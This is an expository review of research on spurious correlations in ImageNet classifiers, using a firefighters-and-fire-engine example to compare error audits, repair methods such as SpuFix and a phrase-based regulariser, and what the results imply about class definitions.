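These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. The reviewers called a mistake spurious if the predicted object was not plausibly in the picture but the surroundings might have suggested it, or if the predicted object didn't resemble the labelled one. The second condition could include errors unrelated to context. Unlike the experiments with noise and grey patches, the review didn't test whether removing the suspected cue changed the prediction.

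For some of the major errors, the researchers looked up the ten most similar training photographs. For one error involving the class "dishwasher", eight of the ten showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view. In another error, ViT-3B labelled a hammer "shovel". The hammer was standing upright outdoors, as were the shovels in all ten similar photographs. No other validation photograph showed a hammer upright or outdoors, so this one was the only sign of the problem in the validation set. These matches are only suggestive, because the researchers measured similarity with the version of ViT-3B that had not yet trained on ImageNet-1k.

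The 0.26% rate measures how often such errors turn up among photographs that people found by searching for the 1,000 classes. It doesn't give the error rate for a particular cue, so spurious cues could still be strong. Suppose that 10 of the 20,000 photographs showed firefighters without a truck, and a classifier labelled nine of them "fire engine". Those errors would make up only 0.045% of the test, although the classifier would be wrong about 90% of the photographs of firefighters without a truck.

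### Sorting the errors of 962 classifiers

Reviewing mistakes by hand is too slow for hundreds of classifiers, so Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) wrote a program to sort the mistakes and applied it to 962 classifiers in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*. The program tests the least serious explanations first and checks for a spurious correlation only when the others have failed.

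To recognise a spurious correlation, the program uses a list of pairs of classes that tend to appear together. To make the list, Peychev and colleagues started from an earlier relabelling of the validation set, leaving out the photographs they used for testing. They found 6,622 photographs with more than one label, which gave 13,090 pairs of labels. After removing pairs of similar classes and pairs that occurred only once, they had 1,019 different pairs. The program counts an error as a spurious correlation if the classifier's wrong answer forms one of these pairs with a correct label. In their example, a photograph shows a ski mask and mountains but no skis, and the classifier answers "ski".

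Spurious correlations explained up to 15% of the best classifiers' errors on artifacts, a group of 522 classes of man-made things. The share was much smaller for animals and other organisms. Among artifacts, the share rose with accuracy, which may only mean that other errors fell faster as classifiers improved.

The program and the reviewers mostly attributed different errors to spurious correlations, although the 15% looks consistent with the reviewers' 13.8%. Of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes, the program attributed 31 to spurious correlations and the reviewers 52, with only seven in common. Two unrelated lists of those lengths would share about four (52 × 31 / 378), so seven could easily be chance. The program left 23 of the reviewers' 52 unexplained and gave 22 a less serious explanation. Peychev and colleagues examined 85 mistakes of all types that the program and the reviewers had explained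 differently, and thought the reviewers clearly right about only 32. That judgement may be fair for errors in general, but it leaves the share due to spurious correlations uncertain.

The program would almost certainly miss the firefighter error, because its list contains only pairs of ImageNet classes and "firefighter" isn't a class. If the validation set contained a photograph of a peafowl with firefighters and a classifier predicted "fire engine", the program would search its list for the pair "peacock" and "fire engine". It would find that pair only if the two appeared together in at least two other validation photographs.

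The error might not get that far. An earlier step finds the ten most similar training photographs, and if one of them has a label close to the classifier's answer, the program treats the picture as containing something similar to that answer. For a picture full of firefighters, some of the ten could well be photographs of fire engines. The program would then use CLIP to compare names related to "fire engine", and if the best match were a vehicle outside the 1,000 classes, it would record a minor error. Otherwise, it would probably record the error as unexplained.

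The same limit applies to many other cues. About a third of the cues in Spurious ImageNet are people or parts of people, and ImageNet-1k has only three classes of people.

### How a classifier can score perfectly

Both audits begin with errors on the validation set, so they can't find a cue that causes no errors there. For example, one classifier might answer "fire engine" when it detects a truck, a second when it detects firefighters, and a third when it detects either. The table shows how many correct answers each would give on two possible sets of 50 validation photographs for the class.

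| The classifier looks for | All 50 show a truck and its crew | 40 show both, 10 show only the truck |
|---|---|---|
| A truck | 50 | 50 |
| Firefighters | 50 | 40 |
| Either | 50 | 50 |

All three classifiers have perfect accuracy on the class with the first set, even though one of them has learned nothing about trucks. That classifier's errors appear when it is tested on the ten trucks without a crew. The classifier that accepts either object still gets those right, because every correctly labelled photograph of a fire engine contains a truck. Its errors can appear only in photographs with other labels.

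Whether the 50 photographs include a fire engine without a crew depends partly on chance. If 5% of fire engine photographs lacked a crew, the probability that a random set of 50 included none of them would be $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. If only 1% lacked a crew, the probability would be about 61%.

The other 49,950 validation photographs might include a few firefighters, but mislabelling them would barely change overall accuracy. If two showed firefighters without a truck and the third classifier got both wrong, its accuracy would fall by 0.004 percentage points. Somebody would have to look at the wrong "fire engine" answers one by one to notice a pattern.

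In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's whole validation set with seven annotators they had trained. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and that 3.8% of the photographs, or about 1,900, contained no object from any of the 1,000 classes. They report that the search query that found a photograph typically determined its label. A photograph of firefighters that came up in a search for fire engines could therefore have been labelled "fire engine", and a classifier that gave this answer would be marked correct.

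Finding out how many of the 1,900 photographs show a cue for their label would require re-examining them. Some may contain the class object, because the annotators marked only objects that people notice immediately. This audit also covers only the validation set, so the much larger training set could contain similar photographs.

### Looking for keywords in the errors

B2T, short for Bias-to-Text, looks for cues directly in the photographs that a classifier gets wrong. In *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023), Kim, Mo and colleagues had a captioning model describe the misclassified photographs of each class and extracted the words that came up most. They then checked each keyword $a$ with CLIP:

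$$s(a) = \mathrm{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \mathrm{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

Here $D_{\text{wrong}}$ contains the class's misclassified photographs, $D_{\text{correct}}$ contains its correctly classified ones, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the average cosine similarity between the keyword and the photographs in a group. A keyword that fits both groups equally well scores about zero. For water birds in the Waterbirds dataset, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "bird" scored −0.09 (apparently after multiplying the cosines by 100). The high score means the classifier tends to fail on water birds in bamboo forests, which suggests it relies on water in the background.

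On ImageNet, the keyword "flower" came up for photographs of ants that the classifier had labelled "bee", "playground" for horizontal bars labelled "swing", and "baby" for stethoscopes labelled "baby pacifier". Kim and colleagues attribute the last error to the two objects looking alike, but the keyword suggests that babies in the photographs may also have contributed.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023), another study of CLIP, also identified "baby" as a spurious cue for "baby pacifier", with an accuracy gap of 62.1 percentage points. CLIP confused pacifiers with the class "water bottle". For can openers, where the cue was a can, the gap was 45.2 points. These gaps can be measured because the dataset has photographs of the same object with and without its cue.

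These errors come from CLIP's own associations. Kim and colleagues ran B2T on zero-shot CLIP's predictions for the ImageNet training photographs. CLIP classified only about 61% of them correctly, which left many errors to analyse. A classifier trained on those photographs would get many more of them right, so a search for its errors would normally use the much smaller validation set.

B2T would then need counterexamples in that set, which BEE does not. B2T groups photographs by their correct class, so a single photograph of a peafowl with firefighters would add only one caption to the errors for "peacock", and "firefighter" probably would not stand out as a common word. Several of the 50 photographs in one class would have to show firefighters and be misclassified, which is unlikely.

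Many apparent classifier errors are really errors in the labels. B2T returned the keyword "bee" for photographs labelled "fly", some of which did show bees. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of 10,980 photographs that a group of classifiers all got wrong however the photographs were cropped. It estimates that 36% of them have a wrong label, or 44% after correcting for errors that its automated judges missed, with a range of 36% to 59% for the corrected figure. Anyone who searches a classifier's failures for spurious cues should therefore check the labels first.

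*From What to How* (2025) examines CLIP's internal components instead of starting from its errors. It flags components that contribute unexpectedly strongly to confident predictions for an ImageNet class, which people then inspect. This revealed over 220 failure cases, including spurious correlations, class names with two meanings such as "crane", compound names such as "Egyptian cat", and writing in the picture.

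The study also compared CLIP with linear probes, the type of classifier in the peafowl experiment. CLIP was better at separating photographs of a class from photographs that showed only a spurious cue. This makes it more likely that training on ImageNet's labels contributed to the firefighter error, but the evidence is indirect because the comparison covers many classes and isn't specific to fire engines.

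### Counting what appears together in training

Counting what appears together in the training photographs could reveal a cue that a classifier might wrongly rely on, before anyone trains one. *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counted how often other things appear with each class. It applied its method, ConBias, to eight of ImageNet-1k's car classes: ambulance, beach wagon, sports car, limousine, minivan, jeep, convertible and cab. Trams appeared disproportionately often with cabs, and prisons with ambulances. The paper didn't test whether a classifier had learned either cue, and "fire engine" was not one of the eight classes.

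ConBias might miss firefighters even if fire engines were among the classes studied, because it compares only concepts that appear at least once with every class. If firefighters appeared with fire engines but never with limousines, ConBias would drop them from the comparison. This rule excludes any cue that appears with a single class, such as hummingbird feeders, which Neuhaus and colleagues found in no class other than hummingbird.

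Păduraru and colleagues give no rate for firefighters. The share of firefighter photographs labelled "fire engine" could be much higher than the share of fire engine photographs that show firefighters. Suppose that 400 of 1,300 fire engine photographs showed firefighters, and that the other 999 classes contained another 20 photographs of firefighters. Then 31% of the fire engine photographs would show firefighters, but 95% of the firefighter photographs would be labelled "fire engine".

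The captions that Păduraru and colleagues generated to find phrases for BEE would give a rough estimate of both shares. Somebody would need to check a sample of them against the photographs, because the captioning model might add firefighters to a caption when the photograph shows only the truck.

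## Attempts to remove spurious cues

Even a partial repair can show what a classifier has learned. Suppose the repair removes everything that firefighters contribute to the "fire engine" score. If the classifier still recognises most fire engines, it must have learned something else about them, most likely the truck. A sharp fall in accuracy would show that it was relying on the crew. Neuhaus and colleagues ran this kind of test on the cues they had found in ImageNet-1k, using a method they call SpuFix.

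### Subtracting the cue from the logit

Neural PCA splits the logit of class $k$ into contributions $\alpha_l(x)$, some of which the human labellers had marked as spurious. SpuFix subtracts the spurious ones wherever they are positive:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l\in\mathcal{S}_k}\max\{\alpha_l(x),\,0\}$$

where $\mathcal{S}_k$ is the set of spurious components of the class. The method requires no retraining and no new labels.

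In this invented example, the classifier originally labels all four pictures "hummingbird", and the strongest other class always has a logit of 8.

| Picture | Original logit | Feeder's contribution | Logit after SpuFix | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeder without a bird | 12 | 7 | 5 | Another class |
| Hummingbird at a feeder | 18 | 7 | 11 | Hummingbird |
| Hummingbird without a feeder | 13 | −2 | 13 | Hummingbird |
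| Barely visible hummingbird at a feeder | 11 | 7 | 4 | Another class |

SpuFix corrects the first picture but loses the fourth, which the classifier had got right only because of the feeder.

The subtraction doesn't remove the cue completely. A contribution of zero means that the picture matches the average training photograph of the class in that direction, so SpuFix treats every picture as if it had at most an average amount of the cue. If almost every fire engine photograph showed a crew, that average would be high, and SpuFix would leave its effect in the score.

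SpuFix raised the robust ResNet-50's average AUC on Spurious ImageNet from 0.630 to 0.763, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. AUC improved for 95 of the 100 classes. For "bookshop", where the cue is a storefront, it rose from 0.332 to 0.932. The network must have learned something about bookshops besides the storefront, though the AUC doesn't show what.

The lost accuracy amounts to about 300 of the 50,000 validation photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues consider this "a rather positive effect", because in classes such as balance beam and puck the object is often missing from the cropped test image, so the original answers shouldn't have counted as correct. This is plausible, but they don't count how many of the lost answers were for images without the object.

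The 0.6-point loss also understates the effect on the classes concerned. The 322 cues belong to 233 classes, which have 11,650 validation photographs in total. If the whole loss fell on those photographs, it would be 2.6 points. The loss in these classes could be larger, because lowering their logits may correct errors in other classes and offset part of it.

The higher AUC might partly reflect how Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet, since they ranked its photographs by the same contributions that SpuFix subtracts. So they also tried SpuFix on the 30 photographs of feeders, canal scenes and flags that they had collected without a classifier. Errors fell from 21 to 7, so the improvement doesn't depend on that ranking.

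### Transferring the fix to other networks

Another network has different features, so SpuFix first has to find the direction in them that matches the cue. It does this with the training photographs of the class:

$$b_l \propto \sum_{s}\bigl(\tilde{\psi}_k(x_s)-\bar{\tilde{\psi}}_k\bigr)\,\alpha_l(x_s)$$

Here $\tilde{\psi}_k$ contains the new network's features multiplied by its class weights, and $\alpha_l$ still comes from the robust network. Photographs with a large feeder contribution have more influence on the direction, so it reflects what they have in common in the new network. If the class has several cues, SpuFix adjusts for their overlap. It then subtracts positive contributions along this direction.

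| Network | AUC before | AUC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.748 | 0.795 | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| EVA-G | 0.919 | 0.925 | 89.8% | 89.8% |

The modern networks have less room to improve, but that explains only part of the difference. SpuFix also closed a smaller share of their gap to a perfect score, 21% for VOLO-D5 and about 7% for EVA-G, compared with 36% for the robust network. The matched direction may capture only part of how a different network represents the cue, so SpuFix may not have removed much. Unchanged accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the modern networks had learned the objects.

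### Making every class equally similar to a cue

BEE's regulariser, published in 2026, acts during training. Păduraru and colleagues add a penalty for each phrase $c$ that BEE has selected:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(c) = \frac{\tau^2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl[w_k^{\top}M(c)-\bar{s}_c\bigr]^2$$

$N$ is the number of classes, $\tau$ is the factor of 100 that turns cosines into logits, and $\bar{s}_c$ is the phrase's average similarity to all the class weights. Each training step treats this average as a fixed target.

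In the earlier invented example, the phrase "firefighters" had a similarity of 0.96 to fire truck, 0.48 to fireboat and 0 to doormat. The average is 0.48, so the penalty lowers the similarity to fire truck and raises the similarity to doormat. If all three reached 0.48, the phrase would favour no class and its BEE score would be zero. In practice, training on the photographs still pushes the similarities apart, because the average penalty has only a tenth of the weight of the ordinary loss.

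To test the regulariser, Păduraru and colleagues removed all the counterexamples, such as water birds on land, from three training sets. They then measured accuracy on the worst-performing group of test examples.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.2% | 9.6% | 18.6% |
| GroupDRO | 38.9% | 8.1% | 18.7% |
| Penalty with random class-neutral phrases | 46.6% | 9.4% | 19.1% |
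| Penalty with BEE's phrases | 57.9% | 10.4% | 31.3% |

GroupDRO gives extra weight to whichever group has the highest loss, so it can't help when the training set no longer contains the difficult groups. The comparison with random phrases is more informative because it shows that most of the gain depends on choosing the right cues. On Waterbirds, random phrases improved results by 3.4 points and BEE's phrases by 14.7.

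The CelebA gain is within the variation between runs, and the improved classifier still misclassified about 90% of the worst group. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments rose much more but stayed well below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. Naming a cue and penalising it is therefore far from a complete substitute for counterexamples.

Păduraru and colleagues report no such test on ImageNet or on the fire truck class. The penalty could be harder to apply there, because CLIP probably places "firefighters" close to phrases that describe the truck. Pushing the class weights away from "firefighters" could also push them away from those phrases. With 1,000 classes, BEE would also select many more phrases, including mistakes such as "osprey" for bald eagle.

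### Adding noise to the surroundings during training

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* changes the training photographs instead of penalising phrases. Its masks mark the class object, and training adds noise everywhere else:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x+z\odot(1-m)),\,y\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss, $m$ is the object mask and $z$ is random noise. If a photograph has no mask, $m$ is 1 everywhere and training proceeds as usual.

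Networks trained only on pictures with noisy surroundings became less accurate on unaltered pictures, so the study left the noise out of randomly chosen batches. It also tried penalizing the loss's sensitivity to small changes outside the mask. With both measures, a ResNet-50's accuracy on pictures with noisy surroundings rose from 52.0% to 63.9%. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 74.4% before and 75.0% after, a difference within the variation between runs.

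With noise training, accuracy on pictures where noise covered the object fell from 12.1% to 9.0%, which suggests that the network relied more on the object. If the training had only made the network more resistant to noise in general, accuracy on these pictures should have risen too. However, the two figures varied enough between the four runs to overlap.

Covering the crew with noise in photographs of fire engines would reduce how much the crew contributes to the class weights. It wouldn't subtract the crew's features from those weights, as training on firefighters under another label would. The study also didn't test its networks on pictures that show a cue without the object.

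The same study gives two reasons why a cue can't simply be deleted from a network. First, a feature that probably responds to mountains is spurious for Alpine ibex, marmot and ski but is part of the object for volcano and valley, so a repair has to work class by class. Second, a spurious cue can be useful. The glare of a flame may hide the match, but it is good evidence that a matchstick is present.

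### Retraining only the last layer

Păduraru and colleagues defend linear probes by citing work by Kirichenko and colleagues, who tested more directly whether networks learn the object alongside the cue. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the type of bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training pictures. They then tested each network on birds with backgrounds and against plain grey.

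| Training pictures with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network that had never seen a counterexample failed on most of the birds in its worst group, but once the background was removed, it recognised them almost as well as the other networks did. It had learned to recognise the birds, but the background outweighed them in its predictions. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logits for a bird alone and its background alone add up to roughly the logit for the complete picture. In this dataset, at least, object and cue contribute almost separately, which allows a strong cue to trigger a class by itself.

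These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which has many bird classes, so they didn't learn everything about birds from Waterbirds. A network also doesn't always learn the object. Kirichenko and colleagues used pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, they couldn't accurately recover the vehicle from the network's features. The puck may be a natural example of the same problem.

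One repair retrains only the last layer, on a smaller set of pictures in which the cue and the class are not correlated. On the standard version of Waterbirds, retraining on about 500 such pictures raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%.

Kirichenko and colleagues also applied last-layer retraining to an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, using ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes. With a last layer trained on ordinary photographs, the network correctly classified 92% of objects on a black background but only 86% on randomly swapped backgrounds. Retraining that layer on pictures with swapped backgrounds improved both results but slightly reduced accuracy on the original photographs. They attribute this drop to the fact that backgrounds help predict the class in the original photographs.

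This is good evidence that ImageNet training produces usable features of objects, and the retraining takes only minutes. But telling nine broad classes apart is much easier than telling 1,000 apart, and a background is a different kind of cue from a person standing beside a truck. To correct the firefighter error with this method, someone would still have to supply pictures in which firefighters and fire engines appear separately.

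### When one repair strengthens another cue

A classifier that can no longer use one cue may rely more on another. Li and colleagues tested this on UrbanCars, a dataset they made by pasting cars onto urban or rural backgrounds next to a second object, such as a stop sign or a cow. In the training pictures, the background and the second object each match the type of car 95% of the time, and both are mismatched in only 0.25% of pictures. They report that methods designed to reduce reliance on one cue often increased reliance on the other, and found similar trade-offs on ImageNet.

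In one ImageNet comparison, whether a training method appeared to reduce reliance on a watermark depended on the measure. The method trains a ResNet-50 on pictures with altered textures to stop it from relying on texture. When Li and colleagues added their watermark, this network's accuracy on cartons rose by 52 percentage points, compared with 40 for an ordinary ResNet-50, which suggests greater reliance on the watermark. However, the difference is only six of the 50 carton photographs. Across all classes, the watermark lowered this network's accuracy by 17.3 points and the ordinary network's by 26.7, which suggests less reliance.

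The trade-off makes sense because a network learns to use anything that predicts the label. If a penalty removed firefighters from the fire engine weights, the network could rely more on hydrants or flames. SpuFix avoids this problem because it doesn't retrain the network, but it can subtract only the cues that somebody has identified. Li and colleagues propose removing several cues together by altering the training pictures differently for each one, which also requires a list of the cues in advance.

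### Adding counterexamples

In the Waterbirds experiment, worst-group accuracy nearly doubled when counterexamples made up 5% of the training pictures, though the experiment involved only two classes and one artificial cue.

In the earlier invented example, 400 firefighter photographs were labelled "fire engine" and 20 had other labels. Adding 400 firefighter photographs under other labels would reduce the share labelled "fire engine" from 95% to 49%. But each new photograph needs a correct label from the existing list, so the firefighters would have to appear with another object that has a class, such as a dog or a peacock. Păduraru and colleagues suggest collecting such pictures but don't report retraining an ImageNet classifier with them.

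Such an experiment would need to keep the training recipe constant, including the length of training and any random changes to the pictures. Păduraru and colleagues tested two versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their recipe on the images of peafowl with firemen, and accuracy was 30.1% with the older recipe and 80.1% with the newer one.

Another remedy would be to discard fire engine photographs that show a crew. Neuhaus and colleagues considered discarding photographs with a cue, or giving them less weight, but rejected this because of the labelling it would require. Discarding the crew photographs would also leave the classifier with fewer examples of the truck and no examples of firefighters under another label.

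### Giving the cue its own class

A class for firefighters would make counterexamples easier to label, since photographs of firefighters without a truck could go in it. The best available evidence for this remedy comes from ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. These include flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, which are all spurious cues in ImageNet-1k. Neuhaus and colleagues compared networks trained on ImageNet-1k, networks trained on ImageNet-21k, and networks trained on ImageNet-21k and then on ImageNet-1k.

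| Network | Trained on ImageNet-1k only | Trained on ImageNet-21k | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.917 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.943 | 0.910 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.929 | 0.893 |

These AUCs fit the idea that having a class for the cue helps, and that some of the benefit disappears when the class list shrinks again. The two Swin transformers are exceptions because their scores rose from 0.808 to 0.877 and from 0.820 to 0.898 after the final training on ImageNet-1k, although the paper describes them as following the same pattern as the others.

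ImageNet-21k also has many more photographs, which could account for much of the improvement. An EfficientNet-B5 scored 0.829 without extra photographs and 0.924 when trained with Noisy Student, a method that adds unlabelled photographs but keeps the 1,000 classes. A gain of this size therefore doesn't require extra classes.

The flagpole is a more specific test, because ImageNet-21k has separate classes for flags and flagpoles. A ViT-B with both classes separated flagpoles from flags much better than one limited to the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes. But having a separate class didn't remove the confusion, since networks trained on ImageNet-21k still had low scores for flagpole.

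A firefighter class could have the same weakness if each photograph still had only one label. Pictures of a truck with its crew would have to go into one class or the other. Those labelled "fire engine" would still train the classifier to associate firefighters with the fire engine class, and those labelled "firefighter" would train it to associate trucks with the firefighter class.

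## What the evidence says about class definitions

Păduraru and colleagues designed BEE to examine whether a dataset "imparts a clear definition of the featured classes to a model". They treat a learned spurious correlation as evidence that the dataset has not done this, because the classifier has mixed up features of the class with features of its surroundings. By that standard, a classifier that labels an image of a peafowl and some firefighters "fire truck" has no clear definition of a fire truck.

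That conclusion is too broad, because a definition has to do two things and the peafowl pictures test only one of them.

### Keeping other things out and letting fire trucks in

A classifier with a good definition of "fire truck" wouldn't predict the class when there is no truck, and it would recognise a truck that appears without its usual company. No classifier does either perfectly, so it helps to treat the two requirements as rates:

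$$r_{\text{cue}} = P(\hat{y}=k \mid S\setminus C_k), \qquad r_{\text{object}} = P(\hat{y}=k \mid C_k\setminus S)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's answer. As before, $C_k$ is the set of images with the class object, and $S$ is the set of images with the cue. A good definition should have $r_{\text{cue}}$ close to 0 and $r_{\text{object}}$ close to 1. For pictures of a peafowl with firemen, $r_{\text{cue}}$ was 93.4%. These pictures contain no trucks, so they can't be used to estimate $r_{\text{object}}$.

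A classifier can do well on one rate and badly on the other. Neuhaus and colleagues mention a pneumonia detector that worked poorly in new hospitals because it had learned to identify the hospital an image came from. In such cases the classifier has learned only the cue. They describe the hummingbird error as a weaker form of this problem, in which the classifier has learned the bird but also associates the feeder with the class.

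It isn't known which of these the fire truck case resembles. Păduraru and colleagues don't report the classifier's accuracy on the "fire truck" class or any test on trucks without a crew. The class accuracy alone wouldn't answer the question, since many of the 50 validation photographs may show firefighters. Testing the classifier on a few hundred photographs of fire trucks without a crew would be enough to answer it.

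Other classes offer some indirect evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks learned to recognise birds even when the background always matched the type of bird, while Neuhaus and colleagues concluded that networks had never learned to recognise the puck. A fire truck is large and distinctive, so networks have probably learned to recognise it, as they did the birds.

To test recognition without context more broadly, Volkov and colleagues cut 96,051 annotated objects out of ImageNet's validation photographs, keeping a third of the picture on average. They also made 38,628 wider crops, which extend as far as possible without touching another annotated object and keep 82% of the picture on average.

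| Model | Whole photograph | Tight crops | Wider crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.4% | 58.0% | 77.8% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.3% | 63.7% | 76.7% |
| SigLIP2-g | 89.0% | 71.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 4 | 75.4% | 59.7% | 65.8% |

EVA-02 and EfficientNetV2 are classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels. SigLIP2-g matches pictures with text, as CLIP does, and Gemma 4 answers questions about pictures. Volkov and colleagues conclude that the classifiers depend more on the scene than the other models.

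The drop in accuracy exaggerates that dependence. A prediction for a whole photograph counts as correct if it matches any of the photograph's correct labels, whereas a prediction for a crop has to match the label of that one object. Many of the cropped objects are also small, and Volkov and colleagues point out that these classifiers learned from full images. Even the wider crops, which keep most of the surroundings, lowered accuracy by about 10 to 14 points. When Volkov and colleagues used only the largest object in each photograph, EVA-02's accuracy fell to 80.6%, a much smaller drop than for all tight crops.

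Cropping also can't replace a test on empty fire trucks, because even a tight crop around a truck would include any firefighters standing in front of it.

### Knowing both objects and still getting it wrong

A classifier can have a high $r_{\text{cue}}$ and still recognise the truck or the peafowl, as in this invented example. A peafowl's tail adds 6 points to the logit for "peacock" and its blue neck adds 4. A ladder adds 5 points to the logit for "fire truck", red bodywork adds 4 and large wheels add 3, but helmets also add 4, reflective jackets 4 and air tanks 3. All the other logits are 0.

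| Picture | "Peacock" | "Fire truck" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | 10 | 0 | Peacock |
| Empty fire truck | 0 | 12 | Fire truck |
| Peafowl, firefighters with helmets and jackets | 10 | 8 | Peacock |
| Peafowl, firefighters with helmets, jackets and air tanks | 10 | 11 | Fire truck |

In the last picture, the softmax gives "fire truck" a probability of about 72% and "peacock" about 27%. The evidence for the bird is as strong as it was in the first picture. No single piece of the firefighters' equipment outweighs the bird, but their points add up to more than the bird's, and the classifier, which can give only one answer, labels the picture "fire truck".

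If the classifier could output every class with a logit above 9, it would label the last picture both "peacock" and "fire truck", although the picture contains no truck. The limit of one label therefore explains only why "peacock" is missing. The logit for "fire truck" is 11 because the equipment raises it whether or not a truck is visible.

Păduraru and colleagues are therefore right if a clear definition of "fire truck" must require a truck, because firefighters alone are enough for this classifier to apply the label. The classifier may have learned what a fire truck looks like, since it could recognise every truck and still make this error.

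### How far the training photographs are to blame

Neuhaus and colleagues call spurious features mainly a problem of the training set. Like Păduraru and colleagues, they point out that networks with different designs make the same errors, so the photographs used to train all of them are a likely cause.

The best evidence that the dataset doesn't make this error unavoidable is that some networks get almost all of the pictures right. When Păduraru and colleagues tested other classifiers on the pictures of peafowl with firemen, accuracy ranged from 4.6% for AlexNet, an early network, to 99.7% for a large vision transformer. That transformer had also trained on other pictures, but one version of RegNet reached 98.7% without them. A newer training recipe alone also greatly improved a ResNet-50's accuracy. Păduraru and colleagues report only correct answers for these networks, so the share of errors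 that went to "fire truck" is unknown.

Neuhaus and colleagues also say that not every network will pick up every spurious correlation. Which class definition a network learns seems to depend on its design and training as well as on the photographs. If every training photograph of firefighters also shows a fire truck, "a fire truck" and "a fire truck or some firefighters" fit the labels equally well. If a network learns the first definition, something other than the labels must have led it to do so, such as a training recipe that makes it less sensitive to small details.

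For some classes, a classifier can raise its score by using cues other than the object. ImageNet-1k has separate classes called "sunglasses" and "sunglass". Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, explain that WordNet defines a sunglass as a convex lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire. But the photographs in both classes show sunglasses. A classifier that tells the two classes apart better than chance must be using something besides the object, such as the style of the photograph. Peychev and colleagues say that more accurate classifiers use biases in the labelling to choose the "correct" class from an equivalent pair. A higher ImageNet score on such pairs therefore doesn't show that a classifier has learned a better definition of either class.

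Classifiers may also learn the dataset's mistakes. Volkov and colleagues found 2,763 validation photographs whose single correct label differed from the original. EVA-02 gave the corrected label for 35.6% of them, compared with 46.1% for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that answers questions about pictures. On photographs where the original label was right, EVA-02 scored 96.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 80.9%. EVA-02 has apparently learned to reproduce some of ImageNet's labelling mistakes. The comparison may favour GPT-5.4 slightly, because the annotators saw suggestions from similar models when they rechecked their work.

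### "Fire truck" as a reasonable guess

For a picture of firefighters without a truck, "fire engine" may be a sensible guess from the training photographs, even if it is usually wrong. In an earlier invented example, firefighters appeared in 400 training photographs labelled "fire engine" and in 20 with other labels. Suppose that 8 of the 400 and all of the 20 show no truck. Then 8 of the 28 photographs of firefighters without a truck, or 29%, are labelled "fire engine". If the other 20 are spread thinly over many classes, "fire engine" is the best single guess, but a probability of 90% would be much too high.

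The defence is much weaker when a peafowl is fully visible. Almost every training photograph of a clearly visible peafowl is presumably labelled "peacock", so the bird is a better clue than the firefighters. The absence of a truck is also evidence against "fire engine", since nearly all photographs with that label should show one. Someone who weighed all of this would choose "peacock".

An image's single label often names something other than the most prominent object. Volkov and colleagues found that in about 10% of cases, models failed to name the largest object in a photograph but correctly named a smaller one. Training on such labels may lead a classifier to name a small fire truck in the background instead of a large peafowl, but this explanation applies only if the photograph contains a fire truck.

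### People use context too

The people who relabelled ImageNet relied on context for some photographs. Volkov and colleagues show two photographs of a white, cream-like substance on someone's skin. In one, the substance forms stripes on the person's face and the background looks like a festival, which suggests body paint. The other shows a woman in a bikini and sun hat on a beach, which suggests sunscreen. They say that either label could fit either picture, so an annotator can only make an educated guess.

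The annotators also relied on context to identify objects only a few dozen pixels across. At first, they labelled everything they could find, including objects that nobody could have recognised outside the scene. Volkov and colleagues stopped this because the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked.

In both cases, people used the surroundings to interpret something they could see, such as a patch of white cream or a tiny shape. The peafowl pictures contain nothing that could be a fire truck. A person might guess that a truck is parked nearby, and might well be right, but that is different from saying the picture shows one. The classifier's output can't distinguish these two claims because it has the same form for both.

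People use context too, so a classifier can be excused for taking a hazy red shape behind some firefighters for a fire engine, but not for ignoring a clearly visible bird. Păduraru and colleagues could test this by giving people the 1,000 classes and asking them to choose one for each peafowl picture. Most people would probably choose "peacock", but the paper reports no such test.

### Deciding what belongs to a class

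Calling firefighters a spurious cue assumes that they don't belong to the fire truck class, and studies of ImageNet decide what belongs to a class in different ways. Singla and Feizi relied on workers' judgement of what was part of the object, while BEE used WordNet's relations between words. Neuhaus and colleagues relied on two labellers and set aside overlapping or identical classes, such as "notebook" and "laptop", as trivial cases of contamination.

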